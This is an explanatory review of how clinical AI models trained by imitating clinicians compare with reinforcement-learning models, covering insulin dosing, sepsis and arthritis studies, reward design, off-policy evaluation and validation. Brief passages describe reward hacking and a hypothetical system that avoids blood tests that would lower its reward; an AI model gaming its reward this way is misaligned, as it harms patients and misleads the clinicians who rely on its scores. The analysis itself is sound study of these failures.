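# Validating and approving clinical AI: models that imitate clinicians compared with reinforcement learning from learned rewards

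## Two ways to build a clinical model, and what it means to validate one

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient data to help diagnose illness, predict its course or choose a treatment. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which developers fit a model to many examples instead of writing out the medical rules. Developers have two main ways to train a model that recommends treatment. They can train it to reproduce what clinicians did for similar patients, or they can define a score for good results and train it to choose treatments that maximize the total score over time, which is called reinforcement learning (RL).

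Models that imitate clinicians have a reputation for being easier to test, explain and approve than those trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) argue for much of this view in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*. They say that RL tends to produce opaque recommendations, and that past records are poor evidence for judging recommendations that differ greatly from what clinicians did. How far the reputation is deserved depends on what the model learned from and what the test measures.

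When a hospital patient with type 2 diabetes needs insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, someone has to set the dose every day, usually from a mixture of guidelines and experience. Too small a dose leaves glucose high, while too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in glucose that can bring on seizures or kill. One conventional rule for premixed insulin cuts the dose by 2 units if the relevant reading was below 80 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), leaves it unchanged from 80 to 109, and raises it in steps for higher readings, with the largest increase, 6 units, at 180 or above. The rule does not account for the patient's kidney function, weight or other drugs. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used it as one of the baselines for RL-DITR, a learned system built from the records of 12,981 inpatients in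 Shanghai.

### Copying the dose

An imitation-learned model for insulin dosing trains on examples that pair a patient's state with the dose the clinician ordered. The state is whatever the record held that morning, such as age, diagnoses, recent glucose readings and the insulin already given. Developers adjust the model until its output is as close as possible to the ordered dose across the whole set. This is supervised learning, or training on examples that come with the right answer. When the answers are an expert's decisions, researchers also call it behaviour cloning.

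An imitation model is trained to reproduce the dose the clinician prescribed. Training need not use the patient's later glucose readings, so if a ward habitually underdoses, a model that accurately copies its dosing will underdose too. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for going beyond supervised learning, which assumes that expert performance is optimal. Developers can reduce the problem by training only on days when glucose stayed in range, so that the model copies doses that preceded good control.

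Matsson and colleagues modelled which treatments clinicians chose for groups of similar patients with rheumatoid arthritis or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then recommended the most common choice in each group. In a variant, they recommended whichever of the few most common choices had the best average outcome in that group. They do not guarantee that the resulting recommendations beat current practice.

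A policy is any rule that assigns an action to each patient state. The behaviour policy is the one clinicians followed when the records were made, and the target policy is the new one to be assessed. In plain imitation, the target policy is trained to match the behaviour policy.

### Scoring what happens next

An RL system trains on longer sequences, in which each step consists of the patient's state, the dose, and a score for how things went. The score is called the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function.

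In RL-DITR, each day has seven periods arranged around meals and bedtime. The action is an insulin dose. The reward is −1 for any glucose reading under 70 mg/dL, and otherwise a score between −1 and 1 that falls as a standard estimate of glucose risk rises. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Wang and colleagues set γ at 0.9, so a reading a full day ahead (seven steps) carries a little under half the weight of an immediate one.

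An RL system can learn a video game partly by trying bad actions, but no hospital could allow that with insulin. Clinical researchers therefore mostly use offline RL, which learns from a fixed set of past records without trying anything new on patients. However, a record contains only the result of the dose the patient actually received. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a "patient model", a simulator that predicts the next glucose reading after any dose, and then optimised the policy against it. The simulator's predictions differed from the real readings by 2.13 mmol/L on average (about 38 mg/dL), so the policy learned from only a rough approximation of how patients respond.

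They also added a term to the training objective that penalises any gap between the policy's dose and the clinician's. RL-DITR is thus partly an imitation-learned model, and it is not alone in this. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, started from an algorithm for type 1 diabetes that maximises

λ × (expected total reward) − (policy's dose − recorded dose)²

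in which a larger λ gives more weight to reward and less to imitation. Many systems that carry the RL label sit somewhere along this scale, and the label alone does not tell a hospital where.

### Where the reward comes from

RL-DITR uses a hand-written reward function, which is common. *medR* (2026) lists three kinds of reward as standard in the field: +100 for survival and −100 for death, rewards for step-by-step changes in the patient's physiology, and weighted mixtures of the two.

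Writing down a reward function requires choices that a clinician may never have had to state. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) published theirs in full in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. Their system, GLUCOSE, recommends an hourly insulin dose on the first day after heart surgery. A reading from 140 up to 180 mg/dL earns 0.2. Below 140 the reward falls linearly to −1 at 70, and above 180 it falls linearly to −1 at 220. The formula then subtracts 0.001 times the square of the dose, so a 2-unit dose lowers the reward by 0.004 and a 10-unit dose lowers it by 0.1.

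By this formula, a reading of 110 mg/dL scores about −0.31, although Desman and colleagues count anything from 70 to 180 as appropriate control when they measure outcomes. The formula penalises 110 because 140 to 180 is the recommended target for critically ill patients and low glucose is the more immediate danger. This is still a judgement, but readers can find and dispute it because the formula is written out. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 clinical RL studies and treats the choice of reward as one of the field's main difficulties. Survival, side effects, cost and quality of life can conflict, and a badly designed reward lets a system score well by means that make no medical sense, a failure known as reward hacking.

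A learned reward replaces the written formula with an estimate from data. One method, inverse RL, infers a reward that would make clinicians' decisions look sensible. Another learns the reward from comparisons between two courses of treatment. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes this as a way to learn from imperfect data. In a third method, used by Emerson and colleagues, a patient draws a line beneath their own past glucose trace, high where control came close to what they want and low where it did not. A neural network fits those marks and scores the rest of the record. So far they have tried it only on three simulated patients with simulated marks.

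Inverse RL can infer odd rewards. In *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*, Asoh, Shiro and colleagues applied it to 801 sequences of visits to a Tokyo hospital. They classed patients as normal, medium or severe by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months. The inferred reward was 0.98 for medium and 0.01 for each of the others, which would imply that doctors preferred their patients to be moderately ill. Asoh and colleagues suggest that many patients were already in the medium group on arrival and that keeping them there was the realistic goal. They also suspect that their model was too simple. A person would be unlikely to write such a reward by hand, so anyone reviewing a learned reward has to work out whether it reflects medical sense, habit or an artefact of the method.

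Inverse RL also has features of both approaches. *OMG-RL* (2024), which uses it to dose the blood thinner heparin, classes it as a type of imitation learning. That seems fair, because inverse RL copies clinicians' apparent aims, just as behaviour cloning copies their doses. RL-DITR does not have a learned reward. Its patient model outputs reward values, but it only predicts the result of a formula that people wrote.

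### Models that recommend nothing

Much clinical AI does not choose treatments. The model in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict Near-Term Risk* uses 43 items from the electronic record to estimate a hospital patient's chance of drug-induced hypoglycaemia in the next 24 hours. Its developers used data from 54,978 admissions. A clinician who sees a high estimate still has to decide what to do about the patient's insulin.

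Risk prediction is supervised learning, like behaviour cloning, and people easily confuse the two. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) contrasts supervised models that passively predict outcomes with RL systems that recommend treatment, which leaves out supervised models that recommend a dose. When a risk model predicts an event, the record shows a day later whether it happened. A recommended dose can't be checked this way, because the record shows only what followed the dose the patient got, not what would have followed a different one. Supervised prediction's reputation for being easy to check therefore doesn't automatically extend to imitation-learned models.

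Product labels do little to clarify this. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers diverse computational approaches.

### Simple and imitation-learned are different properties

A model trained by imitation can be simple, but the training method doesn't guarantee it. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses behaviour cloning as one stage in training a large language model, the type of network behind chatbots. A second language model writes out several rounds of reasoning that end in the treatment an expert chose, and the developers fine-tune the first model to reproduce the whole trace. This stage, which comes before RL, produces a very large network that nobody can read line by line.

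Models that learn from rewards can also be easy to read. *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016) estimates the best sequence of treatments as if-then statements that fit in a paragraph or a flow chart. In *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes*, Paul and Greiner (2025) use survival time as the reward and produce a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. In one simulation, they defined the correct first-stage rule themselves, which was to give the alternative treatment if creatinine (a marker of kidney trouble) was above 1.5 and haemoglobin was 12 or lower. Their method made the right choice about 93% of the time at that stage.

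An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read, such as a short decision tree. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which presents another method for training trees by RL, notes that trees are readable when limited in size. Matsson and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained an ordinary tree to imitate clinicians. Because arthritis patients tend to stay on the same drug, the tree split on the previous treatment and then repeated many of the same splits down each branch. They replaced it with two trees, one for whether the patient switches drug and one for which drug comes next.

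For an opaque model, developers can offer a post-hoc explanation, which uses a second method to account for the model's output after it has been produced. GLUCOSE is a neural network that takes in more than 70 inputs every hour. Desman and colleagues applied SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributes to the output, and found that past glucose readings, mechanical ventilation and overall severity of illness contributed heavily. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they show a clinician only which inputs influenced the doses, not how the model turned those inputs into a number of units.

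### What validation has to answer

Validating a clinical model means gathering evidence that it does the job its maker intends. For the insulin model, this means checking whether its doses match a reference, whether it performs as well on new patients, whether patients do better when clinicians use it, and whether it keeps working after release. On its own, agreement with clinicians shows only that the doses match a reference.

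Wang and colleagues found that RL-DITR's doses differed from those clinicians had given by an average of 1.10 units. In a separate set of 40 patients, its doses differed from three specialists' reference doses by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. For a model trained purely by imitation, a figure like the 1.10 is a direct test of what it was trained to do. For an RL system, a gap may be a mistake or the improvement its developers wanted, and its size does not show which. For example, where GLUCOSE and the treating clinicians disagreed most in internal testing, the clinicians gave 5.9 units an hour on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8, at a mean glucose of 142 mg/dL.

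A validation result also depends heavily on whose decisions the model is compared with. GLUCOSE gave the same dose as the treating clinicians only 27.3% of the time in that test. But Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to propose doses for ten of the patients using the whole record, including later glucose readings. GLUCOSE came closer to those doses than the treating clinicians had (an average gap of 0.9 units against 1.97).

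External validation tests how a finished model performs on patients from places or periods that its developers did not use. When Desman and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten patients from a database covering many other American hospitals, GLUCOSE's gap from the endocrinologists grew to 1.90 units, still smaller than the treating clinicians' gap of 2.24. If performance is measured as agreement with clinicians, external validation shows only whether that agreement holds for the new patients.

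Developers can assess whether patients do better under the model's doses by estimating outcomes from past records (off-policy evaluation) or by running a trial, as Ying, Fan and colleagues did with 149 inpatients in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025). A model that copies senior physicians perfectly might not improve glucose control for those physicians' own patients. It could still be useful on a ward with no specialist, but that would need separate evidence because the patients are different.

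After a model is released, hospitals change their insulin products, their meals and the mix of patients they admit, so a model that performed well one year may perform worse the next. Agreement with clinicians also becomes an even weaker measure of the model's quality, because clinicians see its recommendation before they order. In a 16-patient feasibility trial of RL-DITR, physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Agreement that high could mean that the doses were good or that the physicians merely accepted them.

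A medical device regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a company may sell a product for a stated medical purpose. For products that need review, it weighs the maker's evidence of safety and performance before sale, and asks for more evidence where an error could do more harm. Once a product is in use, the regulator can require reports of problems and order corrections or a recall.

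## What theory says can be checked from past data

Before a trial, a developer's evidence comes from the records of patients whom clinicians have already treated. The developer can use these records to answer some questions about a model almost completely and others hardly at all. The kind of question the developer faces depends partly on the training method, but more on what the developer claims the model will do.

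### Testing a copy

To test an imitation-learned model, a developer sets some records aside before training and then compares the model's choices on those records with what the clinicians did. If the model picks a different drug from the clinician in 3 of every 100 held-out decisions, its error rate is about 3%, and more records make that estimate more precise. The developer doesn't need to estimate what would have happened under another drug, because the test only checks whether the model does what clinicians do.

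The error rate describes single decisions about patients in the clinicians' care. Once a model sets doses hour after hour, an early mistake changes the patient's condition, and the next decision starts from a state that clinicians may rarely have allowed to arise. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the bound as

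J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost over T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, π* is the expert's policy, π is the copy, and ε is the copy's error rate in the states the expert reaches.

The chance that the copy departs from the expert somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. After a departure, every step could go badly, which adds at most T bad steps. The copy therefore makes at most T²ε extra bad steps on average. For 24 hourly insulin doses and an error rate ε of 1%, the bound is 5.76 extra bad hours a day. If each mistake affected only the hour in which it happened, the figure would be 0.24.

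Some problems reach this limit, but many clinical ones probably fall below it. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the performance gap between model and expert grows only in proportion to T. This better bound depends on the model's error rate in the states its own decisions produce, and clinicians' records may contain few of those states. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the model act, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the training set and trains the model again. They tested it on Super Mario Bros. and a racing game. On a ward, it would mean letting an unfinished model dose patients or trusting a simulator. A hospital that uses the model only for advice gets some of the same protection, since a clinician who overrides a bad dose stops the error from affecting later decisions.

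*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the number of records needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the number of steps, rather than its square. This result applies to models trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the action the expert took. It also assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state and that the model uses one set of parameters for every step.

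Medicine fits these conditions badly. Two doctors often treat the same recorded state differently, and Foster and colleagues prove that for experts who vary in this way, the quadratic growth can return if any single decision matters much to the final result. The model must also be able to represent the expert's rule. When it can't, the error can again be multiplied by the number of steps, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) suggests that no efficient method can do much better in the worst case. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitation model the same network design as the expert, which is impossible when the expert is a doctor. A decision tree short enough to read may well be too simple to represent what clinicians do, so making an imitation model easy to explain can weaken the guarantee about its behaviour over many steps.

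Doses raise a further difficulty because they vary continuously. A model can match a clinician's choice of drug exactly, but its dose will usually differ slightly from the clinician's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a copy's error in use can then exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two imaginary systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the expert's records, although a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor copy of the expert.

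This is a worst-case result for copies that respond smoothly and predictably to the state, not a finding about insulin. It also applies to offline RL and to inverse RL without new interaction, so it gives no reason to prefer either of them to imitation. Simchowitz and colleagues find that the problem largely goes away if the expert's records cover a wide enough range of states. Sorting doses into bins can also help. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that if the system is stable and the policy is smooth, the error from binning grows as a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

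Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tracked held-out error and task success as models learned to control simulated robot arms. Task success generally held steady or improved while the standard measure of held-out error got worse, and the version with the lowest held-out error did substantially worse than the final one. A second measure, the squared distance between the model's actions and the recorded ones, tracked success better but still imperfectly. Results from robot arms may not carry over to patients, but a developer still can't assume that the insulin model with the lowest held-out error would control glucose best.

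### Weighting the records

If the developer claims that a model would improve patients' outcomes, measuring its agreement with clinicians on held-out data is not enough to test that claim. The developer needs off-policy evaluation, for which importance sampling is a common method.

Suppose that, for a single decision, clinicians gave drug A to 80 of 100 similar patients and drug B to the other 20, and the target policy gives everyone drug B. The 20 patients must then represent all 100, so each counts five times. That weight is the chance of drug B under the target policy, 1, divided by its chance under the clinicians' behaviour policy, 0.2.

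A course of treatment works the same way, with one ratio for each decision. The probability of a complete record is a long product: the chance of the patient's starting state, the chance of the first action in that state, the chance of the next state after that action, and so on. Only the chances of the actions differ between the two policies. The chances of the patient's responses are the same, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is the record's weight,

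w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

where π is now the target policy, μ is the behaviour policy, and a and s are the action and state at each step. Multiplying each record's total reward by its weight, and averaging over all the records, gives an estimate of the target policy's value. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, note that the estimate is unbiased but can have a high variance.

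The records do not include the clinicians' probabilities of choosing each action, so a developer has to estimate them by fitting a model of what clinicians do in each state, which is behaviour cloning. An RL developer who uses this method therefore also needs a good imitation model, and errors in that model carry through to the result.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have six decisions on record, and a policy always takes the action clinicians choose 80% of the time. A patient's record counts only if the clinician took the policy's action all six times. The probability of this is 0.8⁶, or 0.262, so about 262 records count, each with a weight of 3.8, and the rest have a weight of zero. If the policy instead takes an action clinicians choose only 10% of the time at two of the six decisions, the probability falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.1², or 0.0041. The developer can then learn about the policy from only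 about four patients, whose records each have a weight of 244.

If the outcome is survival, one more or one fewer death among those four patients changes the survival rate by 25 percentage points. The plain estimate can also exceed 100%. Each matching survivor adds 244/1,000 to it, so if there happened to be five instead of four, estimated survival would be 122%. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

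Real weights usually vary from patient to patient, and researchers summarise them with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. If every outcome has the same variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of n patients has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

which is the formula that *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, uses. For the two policies above it gives 262 and 4. For four patients with weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 it gives about 1.06, because nearly the whole estimate rests on the first patient. The formula is an approximation, and a high value does not prove that an estimate is right, but a low one is good reason to distrust it. The stroke study cites 10% of the records as a common minimum. The conventional policy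 in the example has 26% and the bolder one 0.4%, while a policy that chose at random had an effective sample size of 1 in 500 in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026).

Staying close to clinicians helps less when treatment lasts longer. Over 24 hourly decisions, a policy that always takes the action clinicians choose 80% of the time matches 0.8²⁴ of the records, or about 5 in 1,000. This conventional policy is then almost as hard to evaluate as the bold one was over six decisions. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2020) describes the variance of standard importance sampling as growing exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting single steps instead of whole records, according to how often each policy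 would bring a patient to that state and action. A patient's second day can then be used if it fits the target policy, even if the first day did not.

This requires assuming that the recorded state holds everything from the past that matters for the future, known as the Markov property. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) finds that, even under this assumption, evaluation over long periods is feasible only for policies close to the behaviour policy if the process itself changes over time. If the process stays the same, developers can evaluate policies that differ much more.

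Another option is to fit a model of how patients respond, such as RL-DITR's patient simulator, and use it to predict what the target policy would achieve. These "direct" methods avoid importance weights, which can become very large, but they have to extrapolate for doses that clinicians rarely gave. "Doubly robust" methods combine a direct estimate with importance weights, but Riachi and colleagues point out that they still depend on the effective sample size.

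### What the records have to contain

Importance sampling relies on two assumptions about the records. The first, called overlap, is that clinicians had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same situation. If no clinician ever gave 40 units of insulin to a frail patient with kidney failure, no weighting of the records can show what would happen. Developers can check overlap, at least roughly, by looking at what clinicians did.

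The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that nothing missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, say that this assumption is almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, much of which is never recorded. For example, a doctor who hears that a patient has stopped eating will order less insulin. If the record omits the missed meals, it shows only a low dose followed by good glucose, and an evaluation will attribute the good glucose to the low dose. The evaluation would then overrate a policy that gave low doses to patients who were eating, and collecting more records would make its estimate more precise without correcting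 the error.

Small gaps in the record can cause large errors over a sequence of decisions. If missing information makes every ratio 10% too large, the weight is 77% too large after six decisions and nearly ten times its correct value after 24. Namkoong and colleagues also study a milder case, in which hidden factors affect only one decision. Their example is the decision whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives, since undiagnosed heart failure can delay recognition of the infection. In this case, they can calculate the worst value the policy could have for a given amount of confounding. The result is useful only if the later decisions follow from recorded measurements.

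An imitation model needs both assumptions only if its maker claims that patients will do better, not just that the model agrees with clinicians. Matsson and colleagues satisfy overlap almost automatically, because the most common treatment in a group is by definition one that clinicians used. But always giving the most common treatment is still a new policy. Suppose 80% of a group received drug A, and the other 20% received drug B because they had told the doctor about an allergy to drug A that nobody recorded. Both sets of patients do well. Judged from the records, giving everyone drug A would look at least as good as current practice, but it would harm the 20% who are allergic.

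Even a copy that reproduced the 80/20 split would be unsafe if it assigned the two drugs at random in those proportions, because 16% of the patients would have the allergy and receive drug A anyway. Yet every weight would equal 1, the effective sample size would be the full 1,000, and the estimate would equal the average outcome in the records. Matsson and colleagues warn that unmeasured confounders could remain in their data and that the estimated value of their outcome-guided variant may therefore be too high.

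### A learned reward is a second thing to check

The calculations above take the reward as given. Some developers have tried to learn it from clinicians' decisions, but many different rewards fit the same decisions. In the extreme case, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, a reward that is the same whatever happens makes every policy optimal, so it fits any set of decisions.

Less trivial examples come from reward shaping, which adds a bonus or penalty at each step. Riachi and colleagues describe a form that leaves the best policy unchanged:

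F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any score of the patient's state. Over a whole course of treatment the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero once treatment ends, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the state in which the patient arrived. No treatment can change that, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Someone comparing the two reward functions could see very different numbers and find no decision on which they disagree.

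Skalse and colleagues later worked out how much of this ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of treatment. Some remains even with unlimited data. This is harmless when all the remaining possible rewards lead to the same treatment, but they may not do so once conditions change. Suppose clinicians on a ward usually order 10 to 20 units of insulin and keep glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL. A reward for ordering that dose and a reward for keeping glucose in that range could each explain their orders. If the hospital switches to a more potent insulin, only the policy trained on the dose reward will overdose patients.

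Inverse RL also has to assume that clinicians were pursuing sensible goals. If clinicians on a ward habitually give too little insulin, it can mistake the habit for a goal and infer that high glucose is desirable. Asoh and colleagues' method similarly gave its highest reward to moderate illness.

Optimisation also tends to select actions whose rewards are overestimated. If ten doses are equally good, but their estimated rewards are each off by a random amount (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point), the optimiser will pick the dose with the highest estimate, which will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The errors are likely to be largest for doses that clinicians seldom used. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues showing that offline RL can overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, even when an optimal policy produced the data.

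Plain imitation is not optimized for high scores, so its mistakes are not especially likely to fall where the reward is wrong. Some of this advantage is lost when developers use outcomes to choose among common treatments, as in Matsson and colleagues' variant. Under the same assumptions, the best-looking of three equally good treatments will appear about 0.85 points better than it is.

A sepsis model that Riachi and colleagues discuss shows that even a hand-written reward can mislead. The reward penalised high organ-failure scores and increases in them, and the resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, those patients had high organ-failure scores and had received aggressive treatment, so aggressive treatment was associated with low reward. The records contained no similar patients who had gone untreated, so they couldn't show whether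 such patients might have done worse still. Critics could trace the fault because the reward was a formula. Had it been a neural network, they would first have had to work out what it penalised.

A system with more control has more ways to exploit its reward. Riachi and colleagues suggest that if a system also chose which tests to order, it might avoid blood tests that could reveal a worsening infection, because a bad result would lower its reward.

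Validating a system with a learned reward therefore requires checking both the reward and the policy. The reward can be tested on clinicians' decisions or ratings not used to train it, and clinicians can examine cases where its scores look strange. But a reward that agrees with 95% of fresh ratings can still be wrong in most of the cases the policy steers towards, because the policy favours cases with high scores. The evaluation of the policy should also count deaths, episodes of hypoglycaemia or other outcomes that people chose directly. If it measures success by the learned reward, it can show only that the policy is good at raising that score.

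### What a faithful copy gets wrong

An imitation model that scored 100% on held-out decisions would reproduce every habit in the records, including the bad ones. If clinicians undertreat pain in one group of patients, the model will too, and a model that treated those patients properly would score lower. Namkoong and colleagues note that clinicians tend to extrapolate too far from past experience and to correct their mistakes slowly. Plain behaviour cloning ignores later outcomes, so it cannot distinguish these tendencies from good judgement.

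Foster and colleagues prove limits on how far a model can fall short of the expert it imitates, but they stress that the expert can be any policy, not necessarily a good one. More records and tighter bounds therefore bring the model closer to the clinicians it imitates, however well or badly they treat their patients.

A model trained on the decisions of many clinicians may do better than the average clinician. Suppose that for each patient, 70% of clinicians choose the right drug and the rest are scattered among several wrong ones. A model that always recommends the most common choice would then be right for every patient. But if 70% of clinicians share the same wrong habit and the other 30% choose correctly, that model would be wrong for every patient. In both cases the records show one drug chosen 70% of the time, so telling them apart requires data on outcomes, and using that data requires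 the assumptions about overlap and confounding.

RL can go beyond its examples by combining a good decision from the first day of one patient's care with a good decision from the second day of another's. The result may be a course of treatment that no clinician in the records followed from start to finish. That course may be better than any the clinicians gave, but if no patient received all of it, importance sampling on complete records has no matching cases to weight and can't estimate how well it would work.

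## Studies on hospital records

Much of the research on RL in medicine concerns sepsis in intensive care, where doctors adjust intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten blood vessels to raise blood pressure) hour by hour. Doctors often disagree about the amounts, so hospital records contain many different courses of treatment, along with whether each patient survived. Researchers have used these records to study whether a learned policy would have done better than the doctors, and more recently whether RL adds anything to imitation. In all the studies below, researchers wrote the reward by hand, usually as a bonus for survival and a penalty for death, so the results provide little evidence about learned rewards.

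### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these systems is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), they described each patient's condition with 48 variables, grouped similar records into clusters, and treated each cluster as one patient state. For every four-hour period, the system chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. The reward function added points if the patient survived and subtracted points if the patient died.

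Komorowski and colleagues used 80% of the sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, to estimate how patients move between states after each action. They then calculated the policy with the highest expected survival at 90 days and tested it on the remaining 20% and on a second database from many American hospitals. They reported that the policy's choices had a higher estimated value, on average, than the clinicians'. In the second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

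Patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations could survive more often even if the recommendations were useless. Suppose 100 patients look alike in the database, so the system assigns them all to the same state. Their doctors can see that 20 of them are much sicker, and give a vasopressor only to those 20. Eight of the 20 die, along with 4 of the other 80. If the system recommends no vasopressor for anyone in this state, mortality is 5% among patients whose treatment matched the recommendation and 40% among the rest, even though the vasopressor may have saved some of the patients who received it.

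Summarizing records in four-hour periods also loses information. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor starts a vasopressor within the same period, the summary doesn't show which came first. Sun and Tang (2026) note in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that most later sepsis studies kept this period length despite concern that it misrepresents the course of the illness. Newer test problems, such as the MedGym simulator in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), let the timing of decisions vary.

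Russell Jeter and colleagues challenged the central claim in 2019, in a reply titled *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* That year Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two others from the original study, published a more general warning, *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) cite the guidelines for the claim that most available medical datasets are too small for off-policy evaluation, and for the argument that RL in healthcare should keep to policies that copy clinicians.

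In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticised the work that followed for using inconsistent measures of success, setting up the same problem in different ways, and often leaving out simple comparisons, such as a random policy or a supervised model. In some of their case study's more than 17,000 evaluation experiments, a random policy scored higher than RL. Without such comparisons, a reader who sees an RL policy outscore the clinicians cannot tell whether RL found better treatment or whether almost any unusual policy would have scored well.

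### Turning clinicians' choices into a policy

Matsson and colleagues included both of the missing comparisons. They started from decision trees that predict what clinicians will do. Each patient ends up in a leaf of the tree, a group whom clinicians treated in similar ways, and the leaf records how often they chose each treatment. Suppose that in one leaf they chose drug A for 50% of patients, B for 30%, C for 15% and D for 5%. The simplest policy gives drug A to everyone in the leaf. A looser version keeps the k most common treatments and uses them in their original proportions:

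π(a|s) = μ̂(a|s) / Z_k for the k most common treatments, and 0 for all others

where μ̂ is the tree's estimate of the behaviour policy and Z_k is the combined share of those k treatments. With k = 2, patients in this leaf would receive drug A 62.5% of the time and drug B 37.5% of the time. In practice, a clinician would choose between the two, with the percentages as a guide.

A larger k makes the policy easier to test because more patients' records count. For a single decision, each patient in the leaf who received one of the k treatments gets the same weight, 1/Z_k, and the others get none. So 50% of the patients' records count when k is 1, 80% when k is 2, and 95% when k is 3. Over six such decisions, the shares fall to about 2%, 26% and 74%.

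Matsson and colleagues studied the records of 1,565 arthritis patients from an American registry. All had started their first biologic or targeted drug, which doctors usually add when older drugs fail, and had at least two years of follow-up. The registry recommends a visit every six months, where doctors chose among eight options, including no drug. The reward was 10 minus the patient's disease activity score at the next visit. A score of 10 marks the boundary between low and moderate activity, so a positive reward means the disease was fairly well controlled.

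Matsson and colleagues used Komorowski's code to prepare sepsis data on 11,482 patients from MIMIC-III. They kept the 25 actions and the four-hour periods but used only the first 24 hours of care, so most patients had six decisions. The reward, given at the end, was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. For both diseases, they split the patients into a training set and a test set, and repeated the whole procedure with 50 different splits.

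Although the trees were simple enough to read, they predicted clinicians' choices about as well as a neural network that could use the patient's full history. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, the arthritis trees scored 94.9 and the network 91.8. In sepsis, the trees scored 86.8 and the network 88.1. Doctors can check the arthritis trees against what they know. For example, the trees show that when patients taking only a TNF inhibitor (a common type of biologic) change treatment, they tend to move to a TNF inhibitor combined with an older drug.

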